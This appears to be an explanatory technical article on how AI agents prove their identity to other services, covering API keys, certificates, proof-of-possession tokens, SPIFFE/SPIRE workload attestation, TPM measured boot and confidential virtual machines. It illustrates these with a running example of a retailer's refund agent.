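# Comparing claimed and attested identities across networks of AI agents

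## What an agent says it is, and what others can check

Agent identity monitoring means comparing what an AI agent claims to be with independent evidence of what is running. AI agents are programs built around a language model that can look up records, call other services, send messages and move money. A service that receives a request from an agent has to decide whether the sender is the agent named in the request. Most methods for doing this come from older work on identifying ordinary software, and rely on cryptographic credentials and on reports from the platform or hardware the agent runs on.

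A payment processor that handles refunds for a shoe retailer might receive a request to return £180 to a customer, sent under the name of the retailer's refund agent.

The processor can learn nothing from the name alone, since anyone can type it. Suppose the message also carries an API key, a long secret string that the processor issued to the retailer when the account opened. The processor then knows that the sender has a copy of the key, but so might every other program the retailer gave it to and anyone who found it in a configuration file. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that static keys of this sort "do not prove identity".

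A certificate gives the processor more evidence. It is a signed document in which an issuer ties a name to a cryptographic key. If the sender shows that it controls that key, the processor can conclude that the sender holds a secret the issuer associated with the refund agent. The processor still doesn't know what kind of program holds the secret, and a thief's script with a stolen key would pass the same check.

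A cloud platform, or a security chip in the server, can report which software is running and under whose account, and the issuer can require this report before issuing the certificate. The payment processor then has grounds to believe that the retailer's own refund software sent the message, though an identity check can't establish whether the customer is owed £180.

### Agents, workloads, instances and operators

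An agent is an AI system that can take actions, made up of a model and its instructions, tools and permissions. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) emphasises autonomy, defining agents as systems that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision towards complex goals. A workload is a running piece of software, such as a process, a virtual machine or a container (a program packaged with its files and isolated from other programs). An instance is one running copy of an agent. If the retailer runs forty copies of its refund agent on a busy Saturday, each in its own container, there is one agent with forty instances. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for it. Here that is the retailer, even though another company trained the model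 and a third owns the servers.

Engineers do not all use these words the same way. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), treats an agent as a workload that interacts repeatedly with a language model and a set of tools. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), another IETF draft, uses "workload" for the logical piece of software and "workload instance" for each running copy, so the forty containers are a single workload. It also allows an identifier to name either the whole workload or one instance of it, depending on the issuer's policy. Two machines using the same identifier may therefore be legitimate or may be a sign of theft, and someone watching the network cannot tell which from the identifier alone.

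The claimed identity is whatever name the agent gives, either directly or in a message or document it sends. A credential is the key, token or certificate the agent presents to support that claim. Attestation means producing evidence about a workload from a source other than the workload itself. A verifier checks that evidence and assigns the attested identity. The relying party, in this case the payment processor, acts on the verifier's conclusion.

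### Four kinds of non-human identity

"Who is this agent?" can mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four kinds of identity and argues that confusing them leads people to the wrong remedy. The table applies this scheme to the refund agent. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to someone's account.

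| Kind | What it names | The refund agent's case | Usual artefact | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Trained weights, architecture and training history | The language model that the retailer rents from an AI company | Model card, hash of the weights | Until retraining |
| Agent | One configuration of a model | The retailer's refund instructions, plus access to its order database | Agent card, hash of the instructions | A session or task |
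| Workload | One execution on one machine | The container that started at 09:14 under the retailer's cloud account | Short-lived certificate or token | As briefly as the execution |
| Delegated | Authority passed on by a person or organisation | A manager's permission to refund up to £200 | OAuth token | As long as the grant |

Evidence of identity at one level does not establish identity at the next. A rival shop that rents the same model has the same model-level identity as the retailer. A model card, the developer's published description of a model, offers no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes. At the agent level, the instructions, tools and credentials can all change. Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related weaknesses at this level, including prompt injection, in which text planted in something the agent reads redirects its behaviour.

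Workload identity has the best technical support, mainly through SPIFFE, a standard that platforms use to issue names to the software they run. However, workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content".

Delegated identity is slightly different, since a model, an agent or a workload can each carry authority from someone else. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that without proper delegation, agents act under a user's own login and the service cannot tell the agent from the person. With proper delegation, the token names both, so the processor's records would show that the refund agent acted on the manager's authority.

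### Signatures, certificates and tokens

Nearly all these credentials use public-key signatures. A program generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. To sign a message *m*, the program combines a hash of the message with its private key *sk* to produce a signature, σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which succeeds only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. If someone changes £180 to £1,800 in a signed message, the check fails. Producing a valid signature without the private key would take an infeasible amount of computation.

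A valid signature only identifies a key, though, and the processor also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by an issuer usually called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given name until a given date. The usual format is X.509, which websites also use. The processor must already hold the authority's public key and trust its judgement, so the certificate is only as reliable as the checks the authority made before signing. Because certificates aren't secret, the presenter must also sign something with the matching private key to prove that the certificate is its own.

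A JSON Web Token (JWT) carries similar information in a form that suits web requests. It has a header that names the signature algorithm, a list of statements (typically who issued the token, whom it describes, who may accept it and when it expires) and the issuer's signature over both. A recipient with the issuer's public key can check a JWT without contacting the issuer.

Transport Layer Security, or TLS, is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Ordinarily only the website proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both ends do. They agree on fresh encryption keys and exchange certificates. Each side signs a record of that exchange with its private key, then checks the other's certificate and signature. The record contains new random values every time, so an eavesdropper can't reuse an old signature.

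Mutual TLS covers only one connection, but a request may pass through several. Kasselman and colleagues point out that gateways, proxies and load balancers often end the connection they receive and open a new one. If the retailer sends all its traffic through a gateway, the processor sees the gateway's certificate and learns nothing directly about the refund agent behind it. The message itself therefore has to carry the agent's identity to the processor.

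### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

The simplest thing to put inside the message is a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives the standard definition, a token that any party in possession of it can use. An API key works this way, and so does an ordinary signed JWT, though less obviously. The JWT's signature shows that the issuer made the token and that nobody has altered it, but not who is presenting it. Someone who copies the token out of a log file can use it until it expires.

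Proof of possession prevents a thief who has only an agent's token from using it. The agent generates a key pair, and the issuer writes the public key into the agent's token. For each request, the agent signs a short new statement with its private key, which the thief lacks. Kasselman and colleagues describe one such statement, the WIMSE proof token, which contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique serial number and a hash of the identity token it accompanies. The processor checks the issuer's signature on the identity token, then uses the public key in that token to check the agent's signature on the statement. It also confirms that the statement names the processor as recipient, has not expired and has not been used before. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) applies the same idea to OAuth access tokens.

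A valid signature proves control of a private key. If an intruder copies the key along with the agent, both copies can produce valid signatures and the processor cannot distinguish them. Trusted hardware that does not release keys makes such copying much harder.

Nearly all experts advise against static keys. Kasselman and colleagues call them "an antipattern for agent identity". By September 2026, the IETF working group on workload identity had adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version.

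### Why agents make the problem pressing

Ordinary software has all these difficulties too, but agents make several of them worse.

An operator or a thief can easily make any number of copies of a container image, a model file or an API key, and Otsuka and colleagues note that there is no cryptographic way to tell the copies apart. Salowey and colleagues say that instances may last from a fraction of a second to years, and no administrator can approve each of the shortest-lived ones by hand. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an IETF draft from an Anthropic engineer, is written for platforms that host many agent instances per customer, and it gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. There is no settled view on how long such identifiers should last. Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task.

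Agents can also start other agents. The refund agent might launch a second agent to read the customer's photographs of a damaged shoe, and that agent might call a third. OAuth works well when authority is handed over once, but Otsuka and colleagues find no production-ready standard that would let every service along a longer chain trace a request back to the person who authorised it.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that agents need identity infrastructure designed from first principles. NIST takes nearly the opposite view, that the failings are decades old and good standards already exist to address them. NIST has the better case on the narrow question of how to establish which workload is at the other end of a connection, and Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate SPIFFE and related standards as ready for production in their survey. Their argument is stronger on long chains of delegation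 and on whether an agent will do what its operator intended.

Many organisations have not adopted even the old remedies. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and that the rest run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or borrowed human credentials. Both figures come from a survey report by Gravitee (2026), a Denver company that sells software for managing APIs and agents. Gravitee's announcement mentions a sample of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. According to Shadow AI Watch, a website on unsanctioned uses of AI, the research firm Opinion Matters surveyed those 750 executives, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain, in December 2025. The website also describes a separate survey of 919 people in leadership and technical roles in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing, healthcare and transport.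 It reports the two percentages as shares of "teams", so they probably come from the survey of 919.

The two figures also measure different things. The 45.6% is the share of teams that use shared keys when one agent authenticates to another. These teams are not a subset of the 78.1% outside the first figure, although the wording in *AI Identity* suggests they are. A team could easily be counted in both figures.

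Gravitee's figures are rough because it sells a remedy for the problem it measured, and its respondents work at firms already alert to AI. But a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, provides similar evidence. It found that the most common ways of authenticating agents were static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts. Strata, the identity company that commissioned the survey and also has a product to sell, put their shares at 44%, 43% and 35%. These shares overlap, and a static key is not necessarily a shared one. Still, it seems safe to say that at least a large minority of organisations could not tell from a credential alone which of their agents had used it.

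### Three questions for a monitor

A monitor is any program or team that watches identity evidence across a network. It needs to determine three things about each agent it encounters.

An agent's claimed identity may not match the evidence. For example, a message may carry the refund agent's name while the platform reports that the container that sent it holds the retailer's marketing tool. An attack might have caused the mismatch, or a developer might have copied a configuration file and forgotten to change the name.

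An agent's identity should be in use only in the place that policy permits. The retailer, for example, may allow forty instances in one data centre. If a forty-first appears at an unfamiliar hosting company with a valid credential, each relying party that checks it will find nothing wrong, because each sees only its own connection. Detecting the duplicate identity requires comparing records from several services. Kasselman and colleagues would require the data for this comparison to be logged, with a tamper-evident entry for every request that records the agent's authenticated identifier, the resource, the action and the time.

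A monitor can tell whether an agent should exist only by consulting a registry, the authoritative list of agents that should exist, with their operators and expected identities. For example, an employee may have launched a trial agent and left it running with access to customer accounts. Its name is accurate, its evidence is sound and it runs in one place, so without a registry the monitor has no grounds to object to it. The Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organisations keep a registry up to date in real time.

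## Identity issued by the platform: SPIFFE, SPIRE and cloud services

Before the retailer's refund agent can show the payment processor a certificate, an issuer has to give it one. The issuer needs some reason to believe that the container requesting the certificate is the refund agent, but a container that has just started has no key or password to prove it. Developers often work around this by putting a secret in the container's configuration. But the retailer must keep that secret in a store, and the program that fetches it needs another secret to prove its own identity to the store. Vega (2020) calls the secret that all the others depend on "credential zero" in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*.

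The machine and the cloud provider started the container, so they already have a record of which machine it is on, which image it came from and which account it runs under. An issuer that gets this information from them does not need credential zero.

SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a set of open specifications for issuing identities in this way on any platform. SPIRE (the SPIFFE Runtime Environment) is the project's own software for issuing them. The refund agent's name, or SPIFFE ID, might be `spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent`. The first part, `retailer.example`, is the trust domain, the set of workloads that get their identities from one authority. The retailer can choose the rest. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) explains that the name reflects a workload's role and survives restarts, redeployments and changes of network,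 so all forty refund containers can share it.

An SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document) is a short-lived signed document that carries the SPIFFE ID. Recipients check its signature against the trust domain's public keys, which they hold in a file called a trust bundle.

### Attesting the machine

A SPIRE deployment has a central server, which holds the signing keys, and a small background program, or daemon, on every machine that runs workloads. SPIRE's documentation calls the daemon the SPIRE Agent, but it has nothing to do with AI.

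The server will not deal with a daemon until it knows which machine the daemon is on. Establishing this is node attestation. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the steps for a virtual machine on Amazon Web Services (AWS):

1. The daemon connects to the server over TLS and checks the server's certificate against public keys that an administrator installed beforehand.
2. The daemon obtains an instance identity document from AWS and passes it to the server. The document describes that one virtual machine and has Amazon's signature on it.
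3. The server checks the document with AWS, then asks AWS for further facts about the machine, such as its tags.
4. The server issues the daemon an SVID of its own.

The daemon's SPIFFE ID then contains the AWS account number, the region and the machine's instance number, according to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*.

For machines elsewhere, SPIRE accepts identity tokens from Google's and Microsoft's clouds, tokens from Kubernetes, and keys in a TPM, a security chip on the machine. If no platform or hardware can prove a machine's identity, an administrator can copy a join token, which works as a one-time password, from the server to the daemon. SPIFFE's *Solving the bottom turtle*, a book by the project's contributors, rates the assurance from join tokens as very limited because it depends on how people handle them.

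### Registering and inspecting the workload

SPIRE issues identities only to workloads described in registration entries, which an administrator or an automated tool creates. Each entry contains a SPIFFE ID, a parent ID and one or more selectors. The parent ID determines which machine, or group of machines, the workload may run on. Selectors are facts that must be true of the workload, such as the user account it runs under.

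The server sends each daemon only the entries for its own machine. For every entry, the daemon generates a key pair, has the server sign a certificate, and keeps both in memory. The certificate is therefore ready before any workload requests it, and the private key never crosses the network.

A workload requests its identity by connecting to the Workload API, a local channel that only programs on the same machine can reach. The channel requires no password. Segat (2026) points out in *Federating Trust Perimeters* that the lack of a password is deliberate and is why a daemon and its workloads must share a host.

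When a process connects, the daemon gets its process number from the operating system's kernel. The daemon's plugins use that number to look up more facts. One plugin finds the user ID and group ID. Another deals with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, divides a cluster into named areas called namespaces, and gives each pod a service account, which is a name for software to act under. The plugin identifies the process's container and requests details of that container's pod from the kubelet, the local Kubernetes service.

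The workload supplies none of this information itself. The SPIFFE book warns that any selector a workload can manipulate is "inherently insecure".

A workload receives an entry's SVID when every selector in the entry appears among the facts the daemon has discovered, or *R* ⊆ *D*, where *R* is the set of selectors and *D* is the set of facts. Additional facts make no difference, so an entry with few selectors is easy to satisfy.

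### A match and a refusal

Suppose the retailer registers its refund agent like this, with the image hash shortened:

```
SPIFFE ID:  spiffe://retailer.example/refund-agent
Parent ID:  spiffe://retailer.example/refund-machines
Selector:   k8s:ns:refunds
Selector:   k8s:sa:refund-agent
Selector:   k8s:container-image:registry.retailer.example/refund-agent@sha256:7c1f...
```

Two containers now start on one of the refund machines. The first is the live refund agent. The second belongs to a developer who added debugging code, built a new image and ran it in the same namespace under the same service account.

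| Required selector | Live refund agent | Developer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Namespace `refunds` | `refunds` | `refunds` |
| Service account `refund-agent` | `refund-agent` | `refund-agent` |
| Image hash `7c1f...` | `7c1f...` | `e09b...` |
| Result | SVID for the refund agent | No SVID |

The developer's copy matches every selector except the image hash, so it receives the error "no identity issued". Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got the same error when it requested a pod's identity from outside the pod. Without the image hash selector, the developer's copy would have received a valid SVID for the refund agent.

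The marketing tool with the copied configuration file may identify itself to the payment processor as the refund agent, but SPIRE does not use the name in that file. If the retailer has registered the tool under its real name, its SVID will contain that name, and anyone who compares the message with the SVID can see the mismatch.

### Certificates, tokens and expiry

SPIRE can put a SPIFFE ID in a certificate (X.509-SVID) or a JSON Web Token (JWT-SVID). A workload with an X.509-SVID also receives the matching private key and can use mutual TLS. A JWT-SVID is only a bearer token. To limit the damage from theft, SPIFFE requires that workloads send the token only over secure channels, that it name its intended recipient exactly, and that it expire. The SPIFFE book still calls these tokens "fundamentally vulnerable to replay attacks" and recommends certificates wherever possible.

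A JWT-SVID, however, can travel inside a message past the retailer's gateway, where the refund agent's certificate stops. For messages that cross poorly secured systems, the book suggests it is better to sign the message itself with the X.509-SVID's private key. The processor can then check both the sender and the contents, but this takes extra work for the developers at each end.

Workloads can also exchange an SVID for other credentials. Otsuka and colleagues describe how Vault, a product that stores secrets, now accepts SVIDs directly, so an agent can get a database password without first having a Vault password.

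X.509-SVIDs last one hour by default, according to Vega. The daemon replaces each one when less than half its lifetime remains. Uber's *Our Journey Adopting SPIFFE/SPIRE* describes how SPIRE pushes the new certificates to running workloads over connections that stay open, so the workloads don't have to restart. With one-hour certificates, a server can be down for almost thirty minutes before any certificate in a daemon's memory expires.

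The daemon cannot prepare JWT-SVIDs in advance because each must name its recipient. The server signs them on request, and the daemon reuses each one until it expires. The one Unit 42 printed in its write-up was valid for five minutes.

A shorter lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, but it also gives engineers less time to repair a broken server and requires the server to sign certificates more often. If daemons hold *n* certificates with a lifetime of *T* seconds and replace them halfway through that lifetime, the server must sign about 2*n*/*T* certificates per second. For 9,000 certificates, that is 5 per second with a one-hour lifetime and 300 per second with a one-minute lifetime.

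### What Kubernetes and the clouds vouch for

The retailer could use, instead of SPIRE, the identity documents that its platforms already issue. These cost nothing extra to run, but they attest to different facts.

| Evidence | What it vouches for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AWS instance identity document | The virtual machine, its account and its region | Which program on the machine presented it |
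| Google Compute Engine identity token | The virtual machine and its project | Which program on the machine presented it |
| Azure managed identity token | The identity that the customer attached to the virtual machine | Which program on the machine presented it |
| Kubernetes service account token | The namespace and service account, and in newer tokens the pod | What code the pod contains |
| SVID from SPIRE | That the workload satisfied an entry for this SPIFFE ID | Which selectors the entry required |

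Vega compares SPIRE's Workload API with the metadata services that give virtual machines on AWS and Google information about themselves. Neither requires the caller to hold a secret, but the Workload API can distinguish one process from another. If the retailer ran a single agent on each virtual machine, the identity document from Amazon's metadata service might be enough to identify the agent. If the refund and marketing containers ran on the same machine, either could present that document.

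Kubernetes tokens are more precise, and the newer kind is much safer. The original service account tokens never expired and had unlimited scope. Their replacements, projected service account tokens, expire and can specify an intended recipient. SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* states that SPIRE stopped accepting the original kind for node attestation in version 1.12.0.

The last row of the table matters most for monitoring. An SVID contains a name and a signature but not the evidence behind them, so the payment processor cannot determine from it whether the retailer's entry required an image hash or only a namespace. Several entries can also share one SPIFFE ID, so a strict entry gives little protection if someone has added a lax one for the same name. A monitor needs access to the registration entries to assess how far an SVID can be trusted.

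### Who could obtain a false identity

SPIRE's designers assume that the network is hostile and that any workload may be compromised, but that the hardware and the administrators are trustworthy. The daemon relies on the machine's kernel for the facts about each process.

Unit 42 tested this dependence and found that an attacker with full administrative control of a machine can obtain the identity of any workload on it. Unit 42 had not seen anyone do this outside its own tests. The SPIFFE book also says that a compromised daemon exposes every identity it manages.

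The parent ID limits the damage an intruder can do. If the retailer registers the refund agent for only five machines, an intruder on a sixth cannot obtain the agent's SVID. An entry that covers every machine the company owns removes this protection, so the book advises administrators to keep parent IDs as narrow as possible.

Control of the server is far worse, because the server can sign any name in the trust domain. In *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)*, Cappos, Gilman and colleagues (2020) listed possible attacks on SPIRE by target, starting point and the abilities required. In *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part Two)* (2020), they ranked the attacks by multiplying participants' median scores for impact and likelihood. Nine of the ten highest-ranked attacks needed no software flaw, because they followed from SPIRE's architecture.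 In the top four, the attack came from the server. The team considered splitting the signing power among several parties but decided the added complexity was not worth it.

An attacker may not need to compromise the server itself. Someone who can write to its database can register workloads on any machine, or add keys to the trust bundle so that the attacker's own certificates pass validation. Someone who can alter a daemon's initial set of public keys can impersonate the server to it. Where an automated tool creates registration entries from whatever Kubernetes is running, anyone allowed to start a pod can in practice issue identities.

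In each case the attacker gets a genuine SVID, so the payment processor could check the signature, the name and the expiry date and find nothing wrong.

The project deserves credit for publishing all this, but its assessments have limits. The ranking by Cappos and colleagues dates from 2018 and covers version 0.6.1, a very early release. Its scores are the participants' judgements, and one of its authors, Evan Gilman, was a SPIRE developer. Vega takes almost all of the self-assessment's security analysis from the same work, so the two documents are not independent evidence.

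More importantly, Cappos and colleagues left node attestation out of scope, and the book leaves readers to evaluate the security of attestation methods case by case. The project's own reviews therefore cover what happens after a component is compromised in much more detail than how easily someone could give SPIRE false evidence. Unit 42's test fills part of that gap.

### Where a workload runs and what it contains

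Even an honest platform may attest to less than its users think. A pod's namespace and service account describe where an administrator placed it and the name it runs under. They would stay the same if someone replaced the refund agent with a different program. Segat describes SPIRE as checking a workload's scheduling information, which is accurate for entries based on a namespace and service account.

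Such entries seem to be common, at least in teaching material. The Kubernetes example in SPIFFE's registration guide requires only a namespace, and the entries in Unit 42's write-up require a namespace and a service account. Convenience may be part of the reason. An image hash changes with every build, so a retailer that requires one has to update its registration entry with each release of the refund agent.

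SPIRE can check contents more closely if an administrator configures it to. An image hash identifies the exact files in the container image. A version label such as "1.5.1" is weaker, since a developer can usually attach the same label to a different image. For programs outside containers, the Unix plugin can hash the program file, but according to SPIRE's documentation for the plugin, only if the `discover_workload_path` setting is on. The documentation also warns that a malicious workload could tie up the daemon by making it hash a very large file.

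These hashes cover only part of an AI agent. The refund agent's image includes its code and any instructions packaged with it. The hash stays the same if the retailer changes instructions that the container downloads after it starts, or a model that it queries on another company's servers.

SPIRE identifies processes, so it cannot distinguish between agents running in the same process. The retailer would have to run its refund agent and its photo-reading agent as separate processes, with selectors that tell them apart, before SPIRE could reliably give each its own SVID.

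### Running costs and speed

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes the Agent Identity Protocol as a rival to SPIFFE. Prakash argues that SPIFFE needs dedicated infrastructure and issues certificates too slowly for agents that exist only briefly, but accepts that it gives stronger guarantees than AIP for long-running software on Kubernetes.

The infrastructure objection is largely right. The retailer would need a server, a database, a daemon on every machine and someone to maintain the registration entries. The project's book describes adopting SPIRE as "a major infrastructure change". A single server is also a single point of failure, and SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* states that the server's memory and processor use tends to grow in proportion to the number of entries. Larger deployments add servers and can reach hundreds of thousands of machines. Prakash lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix as users,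 and Otsuka and colleagues add the payments company Block, which has combined SPIFFE with OAuth in production. All four have large engineering teams. A small firm with three agents might reasonably settle for what its cloud provider supplies.

SPIRE also fits serverless platforms badly, because they run a customer's code on demand and do not let the customer install a daemon beside it. SPIFFE's blog describes a workaround, a plugin that places SVIDs in a secret store such as AWS Secrets Manager. The code can fetch its SVID from the store, but no daemon inspects the process that does so, so the identity is only as secure as the store's access rules. More broadly, South argues that SPIRE depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure, while many agents work across systems that no single organisation controls.

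The speed objection is weaker. Prakash gives no measurements of SPIRE to support it, and the design suggests that the wait is usually short. If the refund agent's entry already exists and the machine has passed node attestation, the daemon already has the certificate in memory. A new container then waits only for the daemon to inspect it and hand over the certificate, which requires no call to the server.

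Direct measurements of that wait are hard to find. *CRISP* (2024), a paper on protecting stored data from tampering, tested a SPIRE server with daemons responsible for 9,000 entries each, but it measured how many certificates the server could sign in a given time, not how long one process waits. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) timed a similar operation, the Kubernetes call that issues service account tokens. It recorded values of 12.10 and 18.30, almost certainly in milliseconds, because 5,000 trials at twelve seconds each would have taken about seventeen hours. Issuing a JWT-SVID also requires a request to a server and a signature, so a delay of the same order seems plausible when the server is not busy, though this is a guess from a different system.

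AIP is fast. Prakash measured an average of 0.018 milliseconds to create a simple token with the faster of two implementations. Much of the time saved comes from leaving out attestation. When an AIP agent starts a short-lived helper, it generates a key for the helper and signs a statement passing on some of its own authority, but no platform checks what the helper is. A monitor looking for evidence independent of the agents would not find it in this process.

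Prakash's objection does hold for types of agent that nobody has registered. Daemons check for new entries every five seconds by default, according to the SPIFFE book. If the retailer's software creates a new type of agent and registers it at a random moment, the agent will wait two and a half seconds on average before its daemon finds the entry, and the server must then sign a certificate. In Prakash's test, two agents completed a delegated task in about 2.7 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. A helper whose work takes that long could wait just as long for its identity. The retailer can avoid the delay by registering a few general types of helper in advance, but then every helper of one type has the same SPIFFE ID.

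## Identity backed by hardware: TPMs and trusted execution environments

SPIRE gets its facts about a workload from the machine's kernel, so anyone who controls the kernel can falsify them. If the retailer runs its refund agent on a rented server, the people who could do this include the hosting company's administrators and anyone who has broken into the company's systems. The payment processor may have no reason to trust any of them.

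In hardware attestation, the evidence comes from a chip that holds a private key ordinary software on the machine cannot read. The chip also records measurements, which are hashes of the software the machine loads, and signs the record on request. If an administrator loads different software, the signed record will contain a different measurement. Whoever checks the signature uses a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, so they have to trust the manufacturer but not the administrator.

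### Roles and terms

The standard vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the IETF published as RFC 9334.

| Term | Meaning | The refund agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The system that produces evidence about itself | The server running the refund agent |
| Evidence | Claims about the attester's hardware and software | The chip's signed report, including the measurement |
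| Endorsement | A statement, usually from a manufacturer, that the attester can produce sound evidence | The chip maker's certificate for the signing key |
| Reference value | A value that acceptable evidence should contain | The hash of the retailer's approved release |
| Verifier | The party that checks the evidence | An attestation service that the processor trusts |
| Attestation result | The verifier's conclusion | A signed statement that the approved release is running on a genuine chip |
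| Relying party | The party that acts on the result | The payment processor |

The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy, so the processor may still refuse a server that the verifier has approved. One organisation can also fill several roles. For example, the processor might run its own verifier.

The part of the attester that takes measurements must be isolated from the software it measures. Only the kernel isolates SPIRE's daemon from the refund container. Hardware can provide stronger isolation.

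### Passports and background checks

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the result to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to the processor. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the processor, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result.

A server can show one passport to many relying parties, and none of them has to understand the chip maker's report format. But the passport stays valid until it expires, even if the server's software changes. A background check gives a more current answer, but it requires contacting the verifier each time and reveals details of the retailer's systems to the processor.

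An SVID, much like a passport, leaves out the evidence used to issue it. A monitor that needs the measurement itself has to act as a verifier or obtain copies of the evidence.

### Measured boot

A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a security chip, usually separate from the main processor. It contains registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register, which changes its contents according to the formula

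new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that the two values are joined end to end.

The register starts at zero when the machine is switched on. The first code to run, which is usually in read-only memory, measures the firmware, extends the register with the result and then starts the firmware. The firmware does the same for the bootloader, and the bootloader for the operating system's kernel. Each program's measurement is in the register before the program can do anything to hide it.

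Real registers hold very long numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that measurements have three digits and that H multiplies the old value by 37, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits. The table compares a normal start with one where somebody has altered the bootloader.

| Step | Normal measurement | Register | Measurement with altered bootloader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
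| Start | | 000 | | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 087 | 331 | 590 | 834 |
| Kernel | 635 | 882 | 635 | 493 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final values differ because each depends on every earlier step. With this toy function, an attacker could easily work out an extra measurement that would bring the register back to 882, but finding such a measurement for a real hash function such as SHA-256 would take an infeasible amount of computation.

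The TPM signs the final value, and the server sends the signed value to the verifier with a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recalculates the value from the log. If the result matches the signed value, the log is accurate, and the verifier can compare each entry with its reference values.

A TPM depends on other components to supply its measurements, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. The verifier therefore has to trust the first code that runs, since nothing measures that code. A TPM also doesn't protect software in memory. An administrator could start the approved kernel and then alter the refund agent while it runs, and the registers would not change.

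### Confidential virtual machines

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects running software from the rest of the machine. The processor isolates an area of memory, and usually encrypts it, so neither the operating system nor the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) can read it. Early versions such as Intel SGX protected part of a single program. AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, which date from 2020 and 2021, protect a whole virtual machine, so the retailer could run its refund agent in one without rewriting it.

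These confidential virtual machines produce evidence in four steps:

1. The processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents as the host loads them.
2. Software inside the virtual machine requests a report and supplies a short piece of data to include in it.
3. The hardware returns a signed report with the measurement, the versions of its own firmware and the supplied data.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the contents with its reference values.

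AMD's reports come from a separate security processor on the chip. Intel's signing key is in protected main memory, which became important when researchers published physical attacks in 2025.

The attestation report may not include the refund agent itself. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation: the physical chip, the platform's firmware, the guest operating system's kernel, and the remaining software, including applications. In their most basic form, deployed systems cover mainly the first two, and only at launch. The payment processor would learn that a genuine chip had started a virtual machine with known firmware, which could also be true of another customer's machine.

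Attestation covers the agent only if the virtual machine performs a measured boot. A virtual TPM, a software version of the chip, can record each component up to the application. But Thijsman and colleagues found that cloud providers do not always give customers the evidence for every level, so customers may have to trust the provider for part of the chain.

Thijsman and colleagues found that producing an attestation report on SEV-SNP takes about 4.4 milliseconds. Requests within a virtual machine wait in a single queue, so the last of ten simultaneous requests took about 44 milliseconds. If all forty refund containers shared one virtual machine and requested reports at once, the last would wait about 176 milliseconds.

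### Graphics processors

Large language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory that a confidential virtual machine does not protect by itself. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode that protects this memory, and the GPU can sign a report of its identity, firmware version and confidential-computing capabilities. Software in the virtual machine checks this report and then sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU.

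The GPU's report does not identify the model, so the software that loads the model has to measure the weights. The verifier needs evidence about that software too. Someone also has to link the GPU's report to the virtual machine's report. Otherwise an attacker could combine a genuine report from one virtual machine with a genuine report from a GPU in another building.

The slowdown from confidential mode appears modest. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (May 2026), cites tests in which throughput fell by 4–8%, with smaller losses for larger batches. Most tests used models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, so there is little evidence about the largest models.

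The retailer rents its model from an AI company, so it cannot produce this evidence itself. The AI company would have to run the model on attested GPUs and share the reports.

### Fresh evidence

The signature on a report stays valid even after the server's software changes, so an attacker could present a copy from last month, when the server was running approved software.

The usual remedy is a nonce, an unpredictable number used once. The verifier sends a nonce, and the hardware includes it in the signed report. If the number in the report matches, the hardware must have signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce.

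Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces. A timestamp avoids the extra exchange but needs a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. A central service can instead distribute an epoch ID, a value that many machines include in their evidence until the next one arrives. The verifier then doesn't have to store a separate nonce for each request.

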